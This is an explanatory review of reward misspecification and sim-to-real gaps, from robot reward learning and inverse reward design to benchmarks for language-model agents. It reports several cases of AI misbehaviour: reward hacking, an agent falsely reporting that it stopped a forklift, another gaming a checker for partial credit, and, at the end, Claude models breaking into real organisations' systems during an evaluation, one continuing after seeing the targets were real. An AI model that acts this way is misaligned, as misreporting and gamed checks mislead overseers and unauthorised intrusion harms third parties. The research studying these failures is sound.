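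Bobu and colleagues tested this on a real seven-joint arm. An expert who knew the algorithm taught it six features, and the simple ones, such as distance from the table, needed only four traces. In three further tasks, the robot started with two features and had to learn a third. The baseline was a neural network that learned the reward from full demonstrations and was given the same two starting features and more data points. The reward built on the taught feature was closer to the true one with every amount of data tested.

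Twelve people with technical backgrounds who were new to the method then taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, because the pandemic ruled out sessions with the real one. Their features were worse than the expert's, but much closer to the expert's than to random features. When one feature was missing, rewards that used the novices' version of it still beat the baseline, which had learned from an expert's demonstrations on the physical arm.

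That advantage became unreliable when the robot started with no features and its reward had to combine up to three taught by novices. In that case, Bobu and colleagues found no significant difference from the baseline. They suggest that the combined errors of several noisy features spoil the reward, and that using a mouse contributed to the problem because it is hard to judge distances in three dimensions on a flat screen. One participant wrote that they knew what the robot wanted but couldn't draw it. The comparison's design also favoured the baseline, so the result is weak evidence against the method, but it suggests that teaching a feature badly can cancel the benefit of having it.

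The participants also knew which feature to teach, because the researchers had told them. A nurse who feels uneasy about the delivery robot may not know whether the problem is its distance, its speed or its noise. The robot also needs raw measurements to compute the feature from. The arm received the laptop's position, but a simulator with no people can't provide the measurements needed to teach "close to a person".

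### Finding the ambulances

A robot can also learn what its simulator left out by comparing its choices with a person's. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) describes a car that trained among simulated cars and trucks but never encountered an ambulance. Its sensors can register ambulances, but training gave it no reason to use that information, so it treats an ambulance like any other vehicle. The paper uses the term "blind spot" for a situation where this kind of ignorance leads to systematic, serious errors.

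The method starts with recordings of a person driving in places where ambulances do appear. A simple statistical model learns to predict the person's actions from all the features the car can sense. The method then drops features that don't help the prediction or that only duplicate what the car already uses. If the ambulance feature remains, the person was probably reacting to ambulances and the car should have been too.

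The program then compares the car's action at each point in the recordings with the action it predicts for the person. If they differ and an ambulance is nearby, it marks the state as a blind spot of the car. If they differ and no newly discovered feature is present, it attributes the difference to human error. The person can have blind spots too, and in this example has little experience of driving near trucks. The program finds these by estimating what the person would do in the simulator and calculating how much worse that action is than the car's. Two classifiers learn to recognise the two kinds of blind spot, and at each moment control goes to whichever driver is less likely to be in one.

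On a simulated three-lane highway and in a game of catching falling fruit, this scheme scored almost as well as the best possible way of sharing control, and much better than the person or the machine alone. Selecting the right features mattered a great deal. The trees were green in the training simulator but red in the test world. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues skipped this step, the program treated red trees as a sign of danger and, because trees were everywhere, always gave control to the human.

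The "real world" in these tests was another simulation, and in the fruit game the "human" was a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The method also needs a feature that at least correlates with the blind spot. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a sensor that detects 30% of ambulances, which would let the car hand over control in those cases but not the rest. Handing over control does not change the reward or the policy, so the hospital would need someone ready to steer the robot whenever a person came near. The researchers chose to hand over control because recognising a dangerous situation can take much less data than learning how to act in it.

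### Repairing a reward with comparisons

A person who can't name the missing feature may still be able to say which of two runs is better. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's proxy reward and learn a correction $g$ to add to it:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s').$$

The correction $g$ starts at zero. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and collects runs from it and from a reference policy. A person picks the better run from each pair, and a neural network updates $g$ to fit all the answers so far.

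The answers alone are far from enough to determine $g$. For example, if the hospital's simulator scores route A at 10 and route B at 12 but a nurse prefers A, the correction could raise A's score by more than 2 or lower B's by more than 2. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prefer lowering B's, because they assume designers accidentally reward bad behaviour more often than they accidentally penalise good behaviour. They add two terms to the usual loss for learning from comparisons. One keeps $g$ near zero on both runs when the proxy ranked the pair correctly. The other keeps $g$ near zero on the preferred run when the proxy ranked the pair wrongly, so the correction falls on the worse run. Both terms fade over time in case the assumption is wrong.

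They tested the method on the traffic, pandemic and glucose rewards and on a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. In the grid world, visiting a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered, and the proxy reward depends on how the tomatoes look. To compare the four tasks, they rescaled the true reward so that the reference policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 1, and averaged the results of three training runs.

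After two updates, the repaired reward produced better policies than every other method in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, traffic, it matched the best alternative, which learned a reward from comparisons alone. By the end, it had matched or beaten every other method in all four tasks. Its lead over each method was statistically significant in at least one round in every task except traffic. Removing the two extra loss terms made the results worse and much less stable, because the correction began to reward the reference policy's mistakes.

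A program with access to the true reward generated the comparisons, with some random error. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that asking real experts would have been too expensive. It might also have been hard on the experts, since a full glucose run has 5,760 five-minute steps and a doctor would have to compare two 20-day records for each question. In the glucose task, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse again, so the repair had not removed every error a policy could exploit.

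They also prove two guarantees. The first is that the average loss per round shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds cuts it to a tenth. This requires the true return to be a weighted sum of known features, and it applies to a version with extra exploration that the experiments did not use. The second, for the tested version, is that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, provided that the person's answers contain no errors and the comparisons cover every pair of possible runs.

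The correction could make the delivery robot choose the right route for the wrong reason. The simulator has no people in it, so $g$ can't penalise passing close to them. It could instead learn to penalise the corridors that route B uses, which would be enough to put A first. If the hospital then moved its visitors' entrance and the crowd shifted to A's corridors, the robot would still take A under the corrected reward.

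### A reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Inverse Reward Design* that a robot should treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. Designers usually choose a reward by imagining or testing how the robot will behave in certain training environments. The reward is therefore good evidence of what they want in those environments, but it may be no evidence of what they want when the robot meets something those environments lacked.

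To make this precise, let $w^*$ be the true weights on the features and $\tilde w$ the proxy weights that the designer wrote down. A robot that follows $\tilde w$ in the training environment collects certain average feature totals, $\tilde\phi$. The designer would like $w^* \cdot \tilde\phi$, the true score of that behaviour, to be high, but makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the probability of writing $\tilde w$ is

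$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi}}{Z(w^*)},$$

where $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at the job, and $Z(w^*)$ adds up the same exponential for every proxy the designer could have written. Bayes' rule turns this around:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi}}{Z(w^*)}\, P(w^*).$$

We can calculate the strength of such evidence for the hospital's collision weight. Suppose the designer could have written either −10 or 0 for collisions, with a weight of 1 on deliveries, and wrote −10. In the simulator, the robot takes route B (12 deliveries, no collisions) if the written weight is −10, and route C (14 deliveries, half a collision) if it is 0. If the true weight is −10, B is worth 12 and C is worth 9, so with $\beta = 1$ the designer would write −10 with probability $e^{12}/(e^{12}+e^{9})$, or 95%. If the true weight is 0,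 B is worth 12 and C is worth 14, and the probability falls to 12%. The designer is therefore about eight times as likely to write −10 if the true weight is −10 than if it is 0.

The same calculation gives no information about the weight on close passes. Every route in the simulator has zero close passes, so this weight is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of $Z$, and has no effect on the result. The robot's probability distribution over the weight should therefore be the same after it observes the reward as before.

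Calculating $Z$ exactly would require computing the robot's behaviour under every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. The first sums over a random sample of proxies instead. The second computes the robot's behaviour under the given proxy in the training environment, treats that behaviour as $\beta$ expert demonstrations, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them.

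### Lavaland

"Inverse Reward Design" tests the idea in Lavaland, a grid world where a robot has to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The designer writes the reward for a training map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps also contain 5% lava, which the designer never thought of. The measure of failure is the share of runs in which the robot enters lava.

In the two easier versions, the robot has indicators for the terrain. One version includes an indicator for lava, but the training map gives no evidence about how much weight it should have. The other has two sensors that always agree during training. On the test map, one sensor reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target, so a robot that takes its reward literally may drive into the lava to collect the reward. Training doesn't show which sensor the designer meant to rely on, so a cautious robot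 goes to a target that both sensors recognise.

The harder versions have no indicator for lava. The robot observes 50 numbers for each square, drawn at random around an average that depends on the terrain. In one version, the designer takes 1,000 samples from dirt, grass and target squares and fits a weighted sum of the 50 numbers to rewards of 0.1, −0.2 and 1. Lava produces different numbers, so the fitted sum could give it almost any reward. Many other weighted sums would have led to the same behaviour on the training map but give lava different rewards, and the robot can use those differences as a warning that the fitted reward for lava may be wrong.

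The uncertain robot entered lava less often than the literal one in both easier versions and when it worked from the 50 raw numbers. It had more trouble when the designer first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target and then attached rewards to the labels. The classifier has to give lava one of these labels, which discards much of the evidence that the square is unusual before the reward is applied. The same could happen to the delivery robot if its vision software had only two labels, "wall" and "clear".

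### Worst-case planning for the delivery robot

Uncertainty alone doesn't make a robot careful. If it maximises the average score over all the weights it considers possible, it behaves exactly as if the average weights were the true ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sample weights from the robot's beliefs and choose the plan with the highest worst-case score across the sample.

With two possible weights on close passes, 0 and −0.5, the hospital's routes come out as follows.

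| Route | Score at weight 0 | Score at weight −0.5 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 9 | 2 | 2 |

Worst-case planning picks A, the route the hospital wanted, because the plan now includes close passes as a third feature. Varying only the weights on deliveries and collisions had failed. To use the new feature, the deployed robot must sense close passes and estimate how many each route will involve. If it can't, all three routes still appear to have none, and the planner picks B again.

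The result also depends on the point from which features are measured. Suppose the engineers measure every feature relative to route B, so that B scores 0 whatever the weights. Route A then has two fewer deliveries and ten fewer close passes, and scores −2 if close passes don't matter and +3 if they do. Its worst case is −2, so the robot chooses B, even though nothing about the hospital has changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that worst-case planning always needs a sensible reference point. They tried the robot's starting state, its average behaviour in training, and a correction for how much reward is available overall. Average training behaviour worked best in Lavaland, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training map.

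They also found it safer to choose the worst weights separately at each step than to choose one set for the whole journey, because the robot has only a limited sample of weights and a single set may not be pessimistic about every kind of terrain.

A cautious robot gives up more reward as the range of possible weights grows. If the weight on close passes could be as low as −6, route A's worst case would be 10 − 12 = −2, and the robot would do better to stay parked at its charger for a score of 0. A cautious robot also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would steer clear of an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. They expect the robot's uncertainty to be more useful for deciding when to ask the designer a question.

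Inverse reward design also assumes that the proxy works well in the training environment. This is false in the traffic simulator, where the car stops on the ramp and never merges even during training. A robot that assumed the designer was competent would conclude that the designer wanted roughly this behavior.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues require only that a proxy correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that an existing reference policy visits. They call such a proxy correlated, even if maximising it produces bad behaviour. They say reward hacking happens when maximising a correlated proxy gives a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

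The delivery robot can meet this definition. Suppose the current robot takes route A in 80% of hours and routes B and C in 10% each. The simulator's scores for A, B and C are 10, 12 and 9, and the true scores are 9, 6 and 2. Over those hours, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.13, and the average true score is 8.0. Training on the simulator's scores gives a robot that takes B every hour, which lowers the average true score to 6.

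To see how far a policy can safely move from the reference, rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. If their correlation is $r$, the proxy splits into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder $Z$ that is uncorrelated with it:

$$\text{proxy} = r \times \text{true} + \sqrt{1-r^2}\; Z.$$

Now let a new policy visit states and actions with different frequencies. Its average proxy reward rises by $x$ and its average true reward by $y$, both in rescaled units. The average of $Z$ may rise too, and that part of the gain is worthless. It can't rise by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$, the chi-squared divergence, measures how much the frequencies have changed:

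$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}.$$

Here $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of time a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, also known as its occupancy. It follows that

$$y \ge \frac{1}{r}\Big(x - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\Big).$$

If the expression in brackets is positive, the true reward must have improved. Occupancy-regularised policy optimisation, or ORPO, therefore maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty for changing the occupancy:

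$$\max_\pi \; J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}.$$

In the proxy's original units, the bound corresponds to $\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy.

A more common penalty, used in training language models, compares the probabilities of actions in each state. It can miss small changes in action that add up to a very different outcome, as the insulin doses did in the glucose simulator. A penalty on occupancy accounts for the states the patient ends up in. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite Laidlaw and colleagues' finding that penalties based on states often give better policies.

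### Guarding against every correlated reward

ORPO's bound is pessimistic in a slightly wasteful way, because it lets $Z$ use up the whole change in occupancy even though some of that change must account for the rise in the proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) set the problem up as a contest instead. Among all the true rewards with the assumed correlation, an imaginary opponent picks the one under which the policy does worst, and training looks for the policy that does best against this opponent. If the true reward can be any function of state and action, the worst case in rescaled units is

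$$r x - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - x^2}.$$

When the policy changes its occupancy in exact proportion to the proxy reward, visiting above-average states more and below-average states less, the last square root is zero and the opponent has nothing to exploit.

For the delivery robot, treating each hour's route as one choice, the two methods give almost the same answer.

| Policy | Hours on A, B, C | Simulator score | True score |
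|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 80%, 10%, 10% | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| Maximise the simulator score | 0%, 100%, 0% | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| ORPO | 72%, 28%, 0% | 10.6 | 8.17 |
| Max-min | 73%, 27%, 0% | 10.5 | 8.18 |
| Best for the hospital | 100%, 0%, 0% | 10.0 | 9.0 |

Both methods stop using route C, which the simulator correctly scores as worst, but both still drift towards route B. The true score rises a little, even though there is no sensor for close passes and nobody had thought of them, but it stays about 0.8 points an hour below what the hospital could have achieved.

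Liu, Sun and Zheng also give a version for when the designers know that the true reward is a weighted sum of certain features. The opponent can then choose only the weights. This rules out many far-fetched rewards, so the policy can be less cautious. An engineer can also read the worst-case weights to see what the policy is designed to withstand.

When they tested the policies on true rewards that included features absent from training, the linear version lost its advantage, while the general version's results barely changed. A policy that guards against every weighting of deliveries and collisions can still do badly when the true reward penalizes close passes. The general version never relied on a list of features, so a missing feature made little difference. A designer who is confident that the list is complete has a reason to use the linear version, but the hospital's engineers would have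 been just as confident before anyone mentioned people.

ORPO and the max-min method both need a value for $r$, and calculating it requires the true reward. If the hospital's engineers guessed 0.9 instead of 0.13, the penalty would shrink so much that both methods would choose route B every hour, for a true score of 6.

Both methods also need a good reference policy. The divergence is infinite if the new policy does anything the reference policy never does, so if the current robot had used only routes B and C, neither method could choose A, and the best true score available would be 6. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that when the reference policy is mediocre, a strong penalty keeps the new policy close to it, while a weak penalty lets the new policy exploit the proxy. In their tests, where the reference policies were deliberately weak, repairing the reward worked better than penalising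 distance from the reference policy. Their method matched or beat its rivals even when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network, since that policy only had to provide runs for comparison. The extra information came from the answers to the comparisons, which would take up the nurses' time in a real hospital.

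## Simulated environments for language-model agents

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text. A language-model agent can also use tools, such as a function that cancels an order or runs code. Developers train and test these agents in simulated shops, offices, websites and conversations because, as in robot simulators, mistakes do no harm and a failed task can restart at once. The agent's input is text, so most of these environments have no joint angles or contact forces.

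### A simulated shop

τ-bench, a widely used test from 2024, simulates customer service for an online shop and an airline. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, describe how it works. Each task has a database of customers and orders, a set of company rules, and tools for reading and changing the database. A second language model plays the customer. It receives instructions that the agent doesn't see, for example to return a lamp and change the address on another order, and it conveys these requests in conversation.

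At the end of the run, an automatic checker compares the database with the one the correct actions would have produced. It also searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer was supposed to receive. The run scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

Newer environments use simulated users for other kinds of work. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) mentions SWE-DIVE, where a simulated user responds to changes in a codebase, and Cowork-Gym, where the simulated user can observe the agent's workspace.

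An automatic score can also serve as a training reward. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) describe the usual method for mathematics and code. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

### What replaces the base features

*Towards Sharing Task Environments to Support Reproducible Evaluations of Interactive Recommender Systems* (Barraza-Urbina and d'Aquin, 2019) divides a simulated environment into three parts: a simulator that produces a raw outcome, a feature representation that turns that outcome into the agent's input, and a reward function that turns it into a score. The feature representation for a robot is a fixed list of numbers, while in τ-bench it is a transcript that grows with every message and tool result.

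The comparison with base features holds best for the reward. The τ-bench checker relies on privileged information, a copy of the correct final database, which no real shop has. Its score also depends on a fixed set of comparisons, so it doesn't detect anything they leave out, just as the hospital's simulator didn't detect close passes. For example, an agent that processes a refund correctly but insults the customer still scores 1.

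The comparison with robots mostly doesn't hold for the agent's input, because text has no fixed entries. A robot's network might expect 64 numbers in a fixed order, and a developer can't change what the twelfth number means to the network just by describing the change. If the shop introduces gift cards, a developer can describe them to the language-model agent in a sentence, and the agent may handle them without retraining. If a fact is missing, the agent can ask the customer. The greater risk is that real messages differ from the clean ones used in training.

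A developer can change a language-model agent's goal by rewriting its instructions instead of adjusting feature weights. Instructions are more flexible than a weighted sum of features, but this approach has no counterpart to Barreto and colleagues' bound on how much performance the agent can lose when the goal changes.

### Four gaps

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, argue that researchers are rediscovering problems that robotics already has names for. They sort the differences between test environments and deployment into four parts:

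| Gap | For a robot | For a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Noisy, partial or late sensor readings | Typing errors, rephrased requests, other languages, faulty speech transcripts |
| Action | Motors that respond late or imprecisely | Overlapping tools, or a wrong tool with the same name as the right one |
| Transition | Wrong friction or mass | Timeouts, partial failures and incomplete data from tools |
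| Reward | A reward that misses part of the real goal | Delays and fees that the score ignores |

They also propose adapting the robotics remedies, for example by learning a correction that makes simulated tool results more like real ones. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) uses the same four parts and applies domain randomisation by training agents on both clean tasks and tasks with deliberate disturbances.

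The boundaries between the parts are debatable. *AgentRobustBench* counts misleading tool descriptions as a reward gap, but a misleading description changes what the agent reads rather than what counts as success. If the checker ignores a fee that the customer has to pay, the score will be wrong even when the descriptions are accurate. The table also omits the simulated customer, whose replies fit best under transition because they are part of how the environment responds to the agent. Liu and colleagues offer a research agenda, so the mapping suggests which remedies to try but doesn't show that they work.

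### The right tool in the wrong language

Liu and colleagues' main example comes from a study by Zheng Luo and colleagues of requests in different languages. Suppose a customer asks in Chinese for a red jacket. The agent picks the right search tool but enters the Chinese word for "red", and the shop's database recognises only the English word. The agent has understood the request, but the search fails. The table gives the error rates:

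| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

The error rate roughly doubled from English to Chinese for GPT-5 and rose more than eightfold for Qwen3-Next-80B. Every model made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although far less Igbo text exists for models to learn from. Poor knowledge of the language is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

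Tool calls partly bring back fixed features. The conversation can take any form, but a tool's inputs are named entries with a required format, like the numbers a robot's network expects. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, 2026) found that training on correct examples greatly improved the consistency of the language in tool inputs, while reinforcement learning added only small gains.

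The tool descriptions can also be in several languages. In *SEATauBench* (2026), average success fell from 68% with English descriptions to 55% with a mixture of five languages. Most of the drop came with the second language. Each added language also reduced the number of tools described in English, so the test doesn't separate the effect of mixing languages from the effect of using less English.

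### Simulated customers and real people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 people across all 165 tasks and compared the results with those from 31 language models in the same role, using the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

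When simulating users, most general-purpose models made the agent's work easier, like the hypothetical simulated nurses who always step aside for the delivery robot. The models gave more information at once than people did, were uniformly polite and rarely complained. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's.

To measure such differences, Zhou and colleagues score each behaviour as

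$$\text{similarity} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H},$$

where $M$ is the model's rate and $H$ is the human rate. GPT-4o's similarity for short messages is 100 × 2/(1 + 29), or about 7. An overall index averages six scores, four for behaviour, one for how often the agent succeeds and one for how the customer rates it. The best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

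More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour did no better, and the agent's success rate was lower with them than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to the models' difficulty in following the role's instructions, so a low rate doesn't mean that a simulated customer is realistic. In a small test, when GPT-5-mini was prompted to behave more like the people in the study, some behaviours improved but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

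Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the shop tasks. They had sorted these tasks into six difficulty levels based on the agent's success rate in five simulated runs, from 0% to 100%, with three tasks at each level. The agent's average success rate was 50% in simulation and 45.2% with US participants. These averages are close because large errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. On the hardest tasks, success was 0% with the simulated customer and 30.8% with people. On tasks with 60% simulated success, it was 39% with people. The average gap across levels was 15.1 percentage points.

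Some of this difference would appear even with a perfect simulated customer. If the agent can solve a task 20% of the time, it has a 33% chance of failing all five runs, which would put the task in the hardest group. New runs of that task would probably have a higher success rate. This doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because 39% is below the overall average.

The simulated customer also represented some people worse than others. The success rate was 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English, an average difference of 11.7 points from simulation, and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, an average difference of 20.3 points. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

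Changing only the model that simulated the customer raised the agent's success rate on all 115 shop tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer comparing two agents could mistake a difference of this size for an improvement in the agent.

### When the checker and the customer disagree

Zhou and colleagues also asked participants whether the agent had completed the task. Participants judged 70.6% of the runs that failed the automatic check to be successful, compared with 67% of the runs that passed. They judged the other 33% of passing runs to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Passing the check therefore gave almost no information about whether the customer was satisfied with the outcome.

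The checker may sometimes have been right, since a customer can overlook an incorrect order number, but other researchers have found mistakes in τ-bench's tasks and scoring. The participants were also playing a role, with none of their own money at stake. Still, an agent trained on this score would learn to pass the checker, and these results give little reason to expect that customers would be more satisfied.

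Using a language model as the judge introduces different errors. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did and overestimated how willing people were to use it again, but slightly underestimated how often it had completed the task.

Zhou and colleagues suggest testing agents broadly with simulated customers, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the agents rank the same. Their results cover airline and shop tasks, so simulated users in coding or medicine need to be compared with people separately.

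### Checkers that read physical state

When language-model agents control robots, the checker can again use physical quantities. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, used coding agents, which write and run programs, to build 25 robot simulations and 200 tasks. In one task, the robot has to pour a glass of wine. The checker measures any spills and the volume of wine in the glass, which must be between 135 and 165 millilitres. The agent normally receives only camera images and other information that a real robot would have.

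GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each failed all 25 test tasks. They succeeded in 24%, 12% and 32% of 25 easier tasks, respectively.

Scoring from the physical state keeps an agent's mistaken or misleading reports from affecting the score. GPT-6 Astra reported that it had stopped a forklift, but the forklift had reversed into a wall. In a task to separate a fish's fillets from its bones, Claude Opus 5.5 put the whole uncut fish in the pan for the bones, expecting partial credit. The checker detected the fillet meat in the pan and gave no reward.

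But a checker with exact measurements can still reward the wrong thing, as the reward functions in Pan and colleagues' experiments did. One early checker counted valid football goals as misses if the ball passed just inside a post. Another scored an untouched shelf higher than one where the robot had scanned some of the barcodes. Separate audit agents found these mistakes. In about three quarters of the simulations, they also found physical flaws that a robot could exploit, such as turf that launched a football when the robot pushed the ball into it.

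Claude Opus 5.5 both built and audited the simulations, so flaws it tends to overlook may remain. It also compared each simulation with an earlier one, without being told which was which, and preferred the new physics in 76% of comparisons. A judge from a different developer would provide stronger evidence, and a test on real robots would be better still.

### Privileged information in words

Aggarwal and Welleck also tested whether a model with access to the simulator state could help one without it. The first model attempts a task with full access, then coaches a student model that attempts the same task with restricted access. The student may request up to ten hints. Before each hint, the coach reads the current state of the student's simulation. It can describe a mistake or suggest another approach, but it can't give positions or numerical commands.

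In one case, GPT-6 Astra had tried for more than four hours to hold a towel with both grippers. The coach suggested folding it in stages with one gripper while the table supported the rest, and the student succeeded about 40 minutes later.

Across 11 simulations, Claude Opus 5.5 earned an average reward of 0.14 on its first attempt without help, 0.29 with hints from a coach, and 0.34 with direct access to the simulator's state. The hints therefore recovered 75% of the difference between having no help and seeing the state. However, the coach used the simulator's exact state to choose each hint, so the coached model still depended on privileged information during the attempt. A real robot could receive such hints only if its sensors could measure the same things.

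In a second experiment, closer to deployment, a model that had succeeded at a task with full access to the state had to repeat it in changed scenes without full access. Its average reward was 0.17 on the first restricted attempt and 0.29 on the third, compared with 0.14 and 0.22 for a model that never had full access. The first model had also practiced more, so its earlier access may not explain all of its advantage.

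The researchers also had a model write control programs that used privileged information, then trained a smaller, camera-based policy on 1,000 successful runs. The smaller policy's success on two box-opening tasks rose from 0% to 53%. All these results come from simulation.

### Teachers that have the answer

In mathematics, a written solution can play the part of privileged simulator state. Robert and Qader describe on-policy self-distillation, in which the same language model serves as both student and teacher:

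1. The student attempts a problem without the solution.
2. The teacher receives the problem and its solution. At each point in the student's attempt, it calculates the probability of every possible next token (a word or part of a word).
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

As in DAgger, the student learns from situations that it reached itself. The teacher's extra knowledge causes most trouble when the student has gone wrong. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, cut off failed attempts at different points and had the model continue. The table shows how often it reached the correct answer:

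| Extra information | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 77% | 67% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 59% |
| Solution to an unrelated problem | 32% | 37% |
| None | 37% | 50% |

On attempts that had originally succeeded, the smaller model reached the answer 99% of the time with the solution and 95% without it.

The student can't simply copy the better-informed teacher, for the same reason that causes the imitation gap in robots. If $z$ is what the student has in front of it, $R$ is the hidden solution and $q$ gives the teacher's probabilities, the student's best imitation is an average over the possible solutions:

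$$p^*(a \mid z) = \mathbb{E}_{R \mid z}\big[q(a \mid z, R)\big].$$

Suppose two solutions are equally likely given the student's information. The teacher gives "factor" a probability of 90% and "substitute" 10% with one solution, and the reverse with the other. The student's best answer is 50% for each, which is less certain than the teacher ever is. The smallest possible error is then about 0.37 nats.

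The comparison with robots is inexact because a mathematical answer follows from the problem, whereas a person hidden behind a trolley can't be inferred from a camera image that doesn't show them. If each training problem has only one written solution, the problem determines $R$ and the minimum error is technically zero. A student could reach zero error by memorising the solutions or by learning to solve the problems. The theorem is therefore most useful for describing a student that can't yet work out the answer.

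Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, shows what can happen when training ignores this limit. Some students learned to skip necessary steps, and one referred to a "reference solution" that it had never received. Zhang's remedy gives one version of the teacher only the first half of the solution, then adds part of the difference that the second half makes:

$$\log q_\lambda = \log q_{\text{half}} + \lambda\,(\log q_{\text{full}} - \log q_{\text{half}}) - C,$$

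where $C$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 uses the half-informed teacher and setting it to 1 uses the fully informed one. This reduced the number of unsupported shortcuts by 21.7% and raised average scores by 2.3 points compared with copying the fully informed teacher.

Hossain and colleagues' remedy, OASIS, instead trains the student mainly on attempts that reached the correct answer, where it can follow the teacher more easily. The older method raised average scores by 3.05 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 1.98 for one with 4 billion and only 0.14 for one with 8 billion. OASIS raised them by 3.2 to 3.8 points at all three sizes, but it generated 512 attempts per training step instead of 32.

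Gains of this size warrant caution. Robert and Qader note that AIME, a mathematics competition used in these tests, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Hossain and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging 12 attempts per question across three competitions. But all their models are from the Qwen family, and earlier researchers found that even random training signals can raise Qwen's scores.

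### Real systems mistaken for simulated ones

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three real organisations' systems. The prompts stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left it connected. The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. When signs appeared that the targets were real, one model continued, another concluded again that it was in a simulation, and a third stopped. The incidents show that a model can mistake a real system for a simulated one and may continue even after recognising the mistake. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated cases, not a controlled comparison of the three models.
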